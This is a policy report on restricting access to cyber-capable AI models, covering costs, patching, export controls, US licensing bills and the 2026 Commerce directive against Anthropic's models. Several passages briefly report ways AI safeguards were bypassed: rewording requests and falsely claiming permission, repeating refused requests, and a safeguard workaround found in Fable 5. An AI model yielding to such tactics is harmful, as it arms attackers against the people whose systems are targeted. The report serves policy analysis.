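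These figures come from tests of mathematics, science and games, and the rate varies widely between benchmarks. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. AISI has some direct evidence for cybersecurity, from tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, both always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

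Lower prices matter most to attackers who want many targets, because they could try almost everyone instead of choosing targets carefully. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million. If the price fell 13-fold a year, they would cost about $130,000 after one year and $10,000 after two.

Capabilities also move onto cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models on general benchmarks. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need a cloud provider, which might otherwise notice misuse.

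### Can defenders patch first?

The main argument for a short restriction is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Once users install a fix, attackers can no longer use the old flaw against them. The restriction can therefore do lasting good even if it ends after a few months.

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, was the first large test of this idea. After a month, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

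It gave fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. These were the results by 22 May:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
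| Reported serious flaws fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If the unchecked flaws were as likely to be genuine as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the lack of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy is reasonable, because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The figures were also early, since developers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that period had barely begun for many of these flaws. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes, but it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

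Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. In three weeks, Claude Security customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. For much of this work, defenders needed people who could check and install the fixes, not a restricted model.

Fixes can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the finished update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these changes. With $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what a fix was for and built an attack that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. It did this for six recent releases. Defenders therefore have to get updates onto people's computers quickly, however long the best model stays restricted.

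In October 2026, a wave of serious flaws, which some people called "Black October", became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw it as the point when AI's cybersecurity risks began to materialise. Lambert also thought the strain on response teams might show the system working, as more people joined the effort to fix the flaws.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from criminals and concentrate on securing systems. Uren describes a hacker with modest skills who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past them by rewording requests and claiming to have permission.

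That case is good evidence that weak safeguards don't gain defenders much time. But securing systems is slow, and a restriction that works gives defenders longer to do it. The Glasswing figures support both restricting access and securing systems, with much more of the money going to maintainers.

### Does the argument work for biology?

Defenders can't patch the human body as they can software, so a short delay does less to reduce the eventual danger in biology. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much patching matters. Suppose a new hacking capability would do damage in proportion to the number of unfixed flaws, and defenders halve that number every five months. Half of all the damage would then come in the first five months, so a five-month restriction would prevent that half, provided it didn't slow the defenders down.

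If a method for making a virus more dangerous remained equally useful to attackers for 20 years, a five-month restriction would prevent only about 2% of the expected damage. That could still be worthwhile if an attack might kill millions of people.

Biology therefore needs restrictions that last much longer, or defences that developers can build while the restrictions hold. A few months could be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders. But building vaccine factories and detection systems takes years, and open-weight models may catch up before then.

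### China's draft export controls

Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese, so decisions in Beijing affect how long American companies' restrictions remain useful. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

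The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't apply to a model like GLM-5.3, whose weights people could already download. Other open-source exports would get a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

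If China used these rules to hold back its most capable models, the lag could grow, and American restrictions would then last longer. A broad halt looks unlikely given the exemption and the simpler licensing, and Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the following month.

American restrictions may also increase demand for these models. RUSI warns that countries worried about losing access to American models have more reason to rely on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

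### What survives publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, account checks, monitoring and classifiers no longer protect it. Refusals may not help much either. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on some tasks by repeating the request a few times.

Removing a capability before publishing a model, through data filtering or a removable module, is the only restriction that still offers much protection afterwards. A developer could publish the reduced model and keep the full one for vetted users.

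Removing knowledge from a model protects well against casual users but much less well against skilled ones, who can fine-tune the model to restore it. If someone later finds an easier way to restore the knowledge, the developer can't strengthen the protection in copies people already have.

The protection also depends on what other developers release, because a filtered model does little to stop attackers who can download an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

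## What licensing schemes have been proposed?

One company can't stop another from releasing the same capability, but a licensing law could bind every developer in a country. The best-known proposals of 2023 would have licensed developers or their models. The main bills put forward in the US Congress in 2026 would not, although one would license the auditors who check developers. Other proposals would vet users, and US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and drugs have long needed a kind of user licence.

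### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the US should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also called for independent audits and for rules that wouldn't burden small companies.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered licensing in more detail. They wanted governments to set safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models and to require developers to register and report on their work. Licences were one way to enforce the standards. A company might need one to release a model, or even to start training it. A training licence would cover dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model's weights.

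In September 2023, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before deploying them, manage their risks and report incidents.

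These proposals were mainly about who could build or release a model, though a regulator could have added conditions on which customers got which capabilities.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent checks on developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

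On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they had developed as part of the same framework. It applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and gives larger developers more duties:

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
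| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The disclosure statement comes closest to a developer licence, because a large developer couldn't build, release or run a frontier model without it. But it is a form of registration, since it covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model looks dangerous.

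Licences would go only to the organisations that check the very large developers. To get one, an organisation would have to show the Department of Commerce that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing risk. It could lose the licence if the precautions it had approved proved inadequate. It would have to report at least every six months, and alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

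The Secretary could then order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including for "particular persons or categories of persons". The government could use this power to create access tiers, for example by letting hospitals' security teams keep using a model while the public lost access. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could follow it with a 90-day final order, renewable for as long as the danger lasted.

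The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could already get from sources other than AI models, so a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. This partly solves the problem of several companies each claiming that its own release added nothing. However, the clause on weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a company might argue that help from an open-weight model is public.

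The bill would create no federal release licence, and it would also stop states from requiring developers, on grounds of catastrophic risk, to get approval before a release. Unlike the June draft, it sets no time limit on this restriction on states.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, was introduced on the same day and doesn't create a licence either. It would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system might cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Each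 year, the department would issue a rule updating the list of companies and systems covered.

A shutdown order works on a model that the developer runs, but not on copies of open weights on other people's computers. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power exclusive unless another law expressly refers to it.

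None of these proposals has become law. Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but expected no quick result (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

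### Proposals for vetting users

The bills mostly leave companies to choose who may use a restricted capability. Researchers have suggested several ways to make that choice, only some of which involve a regulator.

*Asymmetry by Design* proposes "differential access", an approach that favours cyber defenders. A developer first works out how much a model could help attackers and which systems it most wants to protect. It then considers how safely each possible user could handle the model and how much other people depend on that user's security. A small company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals would score highly on the second measure. Users generally need more mature security to get access to more dangerous capabilities.

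The proposal includes four example schemes for cybersecurity:

- Many start-ups and security vendors get early access and financial incentives to build tools that protect critical infrastructure.
- Many independent security researchers get permission to use dual-use abilities, such as writing exploits, while the developer monitors them.
- A small group of trusted defenders gets early access to find flaws in important software.
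- Very few people get direct access. The model's operator, possibly a government, uses it to test other organisations' defences.

Project Glasswing closely resembles the third scheme. The fourth would help an organisation that couldn't be trusted to keep a powerful model secure, because the organisation would receive only the test results. All four could run without a licence, so a developer could still choose its customers badly.

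The first version of Wybitul's credential scheme would let users ask ordinary questions without a check, but those asking about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity would have to prove that they belong to a suitable institution. The requirements would be public, so that scientists could get the credential before they need it.

If the system was confident that an answer belonged to a high-risk subject, an unverified user would get a refusal explaining which credential was missing. In borderline cases the model would answer, and the company would log the exchange for later review. This would spare many legitimate users an interruption, but reviewers would see a dangerous answer only after the user had received it.

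Wybitul expects false alarms to cause friction, and thinks companies may need outside coordination before they all adopt such a system. Without coordination, a company that checked credentials could lose customers to one that didn't. A government could solve this by issuing the credential itself and requiring every provider to check it, which would make the scheme a user licence.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators or independent evaluators decide how widely each AI system may spread. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone could download its models anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks that get stricter as models become more capable. Tier 3 is for systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use, under full monitoring.

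An evaluator would give a system a tier from 1 to 3 for its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). The highest of these decides the result:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

Suppose a company designs a chemistry tutor for schools. Its purpose and modest ability suggest Tier 1, but it can act on the internet for days without supervision, which suggests Tier 3. The tutor goes into Tier 3 because an educational purpose can't offset a dangerous level of autonomy.

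The rule is easy to apply once someone has chosen the ratings, but Toh and Jain give few exact thresholds for choosing them. The rule could also be very restrictive. Good safeguards widen access only within a tier, so a leading public model such as Fable 5.2 would presumably go into Tier 3, and ordinary customers would lose access to it. NTI's voluntary framework for biological tools is more flexible because it allows wider access through an API than by download.

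Toh and Jain acknowledge that their proposal would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish weights anyway. They think it would slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive.

### Licences for pathogens and drugs

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the US may possess certain pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Congress tightened the rules after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together.

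A laboratory has to register and appoint an official responsible for following the rules. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, looking for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal record. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, sometimes without warning. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also keep assessing whether its staff are trustworthy. Taxpayers fund the inspections, and laboratories pay for the locks, records, training and staff time.

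*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules changed. The number of researchers grew after 2002, but each million dollars of US funding produced far fewer papers, making the research two to five times as expensive by that measure. The rules may not explain the whole increase, because funding also rose rapidly after the 2001 attacks, and new laboratories take time to produce results.

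It is much harder to tell whether the programme has made people safer. Biological attacks were rare before it existed, so their rarity since then proves little. Serious accidents have still happened. In 2015 the Defense Department found that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army facility in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax bacteria that its staff thought they had killed. The samples reached nearly 200 laboratories. Insiders are a problem too, because an experienced scientist at a biodefence laboratory is the sort of person who would get a licence. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on such a scientist, who worked at the Army's main biodefence laboratory and died before facing trial.

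The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies, pharmacies, doctors and researchers who handle controlled drugs, and its investigators can inspect their records and storage. Scientists who want to study drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted category, must also have federal health officials review their research plans. Fees from registrants pay for the system. In 2020, the DEA set the fee for researchers at $296 a year.

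Delay can be a greater burden on researchers than the fee. Nora Volkow, a former director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that a new Schedule I registration could take more than a year. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 simplified the process for some researchers.

Registration didn't prevent the US opioid epidemic, in which registered companies, doctors and pharmacies supplied many of the pills. The DEA knew who the suppliers were, but the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond and hadn't made good use of its data or its strongest enforcement powers.

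In one respect, a licence to use AI would be easier to supervise than a licence to work with bacteria. An AI provider can log every request, but a laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single vial without leaving any record. The provider loses this advantage if the user has downloaded the weights, and the advantage is much smaller under zero data retention.

### Arguments against licensing

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. AI licensing raises the same suspicion because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and the Great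 American AI Act draft came out. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI shaped the draft, but few small competitors could get such meetings.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so start-ups would avoid those duties. But such exemptions may also cover dangerous models. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer can keep a training run just below a computing threshold, then add abilities with cheap further training. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so more dangerous models could escape the rules as training becomes more efficient.

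Licensing also needs a standard that companies can understand and regulators can apply. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. In Ball's view, the US already had de facto licensing by June 2026, after an executive order set up officially voluntary testing. Companies couldn't find out what they had to do to get approval, because officials didn't know either. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until they had a standard, which he thought might be out of date within months.

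Delay is expensive because, as Ball explains, developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. It also postpones the practical experience developers need to improve their safeguards.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models but wants it to publish the capabilities that trigger a review and set a deadline for finishing it. If officials missed the deadline, the company could release the model unless they cited a specific legal power to stop it. This would put useful pressure on a slow regulator, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the regulator was short of staff.

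Vague criteria are still a risk even when the deadline is clear. The FRONTIER Act's criterion is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two careful auditors could easily disagree about that. A stricter rule, such as a fixed score on a hacking test, would be more predictable, but developers could train their models to get whichever score led to approval.

The third danger is political misuse. An official who can refuse a licence might use it to punish a company over an unrelated dispute or to reward a president's supporters. De Mooy would make this harder by requiring written reasons, a clear way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Informal pressure offers none of these protections, so a company worried about political favouritism might prefer a formal licence. Formal licensing would probably need a new law, because the president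 lacks clear legal authority to require approval before release, a problem Ball discussed with Lawfare in May.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit political misuse without creating a release licence. The federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, and a company could sue over any other attempt. But officials could still give a different reason for the restriction. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a company could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company might lose much of its best sales period and never get a ruling from a judge.

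### Published frameworks and independent audits

Ball's alternative starts with the safety frameworks that leading developers already write. California, New York and Illinois require these developers to publish them, and Ball would require it nationally. Private auditors would check whether each developer was following its framework, including when it used unreleased models for its own research. The government would license the auditors, much as it licenses accountants.

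Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay more than government agencies, buy computing quickly and experiment with new methods, such as using AI to audit a company continuously. Foreign governments might also trust them more than a US agency. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could encourage it by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits or buying only from them. Even without such measures, insurers and large customers might avoid a company that had failed an audit.

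The audits would cover the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had already argued that the law should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Developers produce many models, and Ball expects some may eventually change from day to day or differ for every user. A regulator would struggle to license each release if the model changed before it could be tested.

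The weakness is that a company could pass by keeping promises that it had written to be easy. Ball accepts this criticism but thinks that companies are currently best placed to write the frameworks, and that auditors would learn enough to improve them. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed organisations would judge whether very large developers followed their frameworks and also whether those frameworks were adequate.

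Those organisations would still depend on the developers for business. The Department of Commerce could revoke a careless auditor's licence, but developers might be more likely to rehire a lenient one. The bill also protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which gives them less reason to be strict. Ball also has an interest in the outcome. Ball wrote the essay shortly before joining OpenAI and while affiliated with Fathom, which promotes this kind of auditing.

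An auditor with full access to a company's records could also work out unpublished figures on its access programmes. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors that access, but their job would be to assess catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't specifically require them to count the scientists and defenders whom a company wrongly turns away.

### Who decides, and who pays

| Scheme | What needs a licence | Who decides | Main criteria | Who pays |
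|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | Developers of advanced or sensitive models | An independent oversight body | Testing, risk management and incident reporting | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors of very large developers | Department of Commerce | Independence and an adequate plan for assessing risk | Developers hire the auditors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing | Department of Homeland Security, in emergencies | Danger of catastrophic harm | Developers maintain the shutdown controls |
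| Differential access | Nothing | The developer | The model's abilities, and the user's security and importance | Mostly the developer, perhaps with subsidies |
| Wybitul | Nothing, though users need a credential | The developer, relying on outside verifiers | Institutional affiliation, matched to the subject | Not specified |
| Toh and Jain | Use of the most capable systems, in effect | Regulators or independent evaluators | The highest of four tier ratings | Not specified |
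| Select Agent Program | Laboratories, with checks on their staff | CDC and Department of Agriculture, with FBI checks | Criminal record, safety and security | Taxpayers and laboratories |
| Controlled-substance registration | Companies, pharmacies, doctors and researchers | DEA | Legal eligibility, security and, for Schedule I, the research plan | Registrants, through fees |
| Ball's alternative | Auditors | Government licenses auditors, who certify developers | Whether a company follows its published framework | Not specified |

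## How did the US government come to decide who gets access?

Congress hasn't passed any of the licensing bills, but in June 2026 the executive branch began deciding who could use particular AI models. President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Ten days later, before that process existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models.

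### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its third section gave agencies 60 days to design a system for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, but it doesn't cover biology.

The agencies had to create a classified benchmark to test what a model can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials could share their assessments with developers, but the public wouldn't know where the threshold was.

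A developer could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

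An earlier outline of the order would have given the government 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the shorter period and a clause on licensing as a sign that the administration wanted to see what new models could do without formally approving them.

Under that clause, the section doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can't use the section to make approval compulsory, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump couldn't have created a compulsory system without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so without one. The Commerce Department soon found a statute to rely on.

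### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after the US government and others had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The letter followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

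A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. The directive therefore also applied to some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night, although the directive didn't require it to cut off Americans. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It even switched off Mythos 5, which was available only to organisations it had vetted, because their employees could still include foreign nationals.

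Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company disagreed that a narrow weakness justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and said the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

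The Commerce Department declined to comment, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the administration's case, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. In his account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort against a company that had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

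### How the controls ended

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to the trusted partners listed in an attachment to his letter, or to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

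Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This was presumably because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. By then, Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, report serious jailbreaks, and provide computing for government research. It also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers.

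The government still had a part in choosing who could use Mythos after the controls were lifted. Anthropic restored access for some US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government to bring back its other partners, including those abroad. By the autumn, Anthropic was also working with officials to review every application for its highest cybersecurity tier, although no export licence was involved.

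### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for a staged release so that the government could test the model first, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time.

OpenAI's public announcement was milder. It described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials the names. Altman's memo suggests that officials could reject names, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies.

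No export control order applied to GPT-5.6, and the framework that Trump had ordered didn't exist yet. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the most powerful version, scored below the company's Critical threshold. Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in Firefox and Chrome but didn't produce a working one (Fortune, 2026).

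OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. But it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". The official said release decisions rested entirely with the companies and cited the executive order's clause on licensing.

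A week earlier, after lifting the controls on Anthropic, Lutnick had described the government's role differently. He wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements can be accurate, because Fable 5 was under a formal order and GPT-5.6 wasn't. But in both cases the public got the model only after officials were satisfied.

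| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Vetted organisations | Public | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Listed partners | No customers | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Selected US organisations | Public | Approved companies |
| 9 July | Vetted organisations | Public | Public |

### The unpublished framework and the Accord

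The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In a 9 September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework and objected to giving the government priority access to new models through a confidential process.

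The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In December the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, so the framework evidently doesn't prevent all such sharing.

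Officials have a good reason to keep parts of the framework secret. Publishing the benchmark's tests might let developers train for the tests and show attackers which techniques the government worries about. This doesn't justify hiding how long a review can take, how officials choose trusted partners, or how a rejected company can appeal.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding, according to Open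 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

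These commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, so they do little to determine who gets restricted capabilities. An auditor could examine a company's access programme only if the new standards or the company's contract cover it.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls restrict the goods, software and technical information that US companies may send to other countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on civilian items with possible military uses. BIS can publish a rule for everyone, or privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.

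The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

If a US company shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Texas, the regulations treat this as an export to Brazil. Commerce needed this concept, called a deemed export, to restrict foreign nationals' access inside the United States. But the rule applies only when a company releases technology or source code to someone, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on what the users receive.

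Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers whether Commerce could control the model's weights, its outputs, or any use of it. The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers needed to improve the safeguards.

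Customers do receive outputs, and some of these might count as technology under the regulations, which define it to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. This could justify blocking some answers, but a ban on all foreign use also blocks help with spreadsheets and school essays. Commerce would therefore have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't hold back the dangerous answers, and the company and the government disagreed about that. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves rather than particular kinds of output, and it didn't identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build.

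The remaining theory is that any use of the model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export, and that companies have relied on those opinions since.

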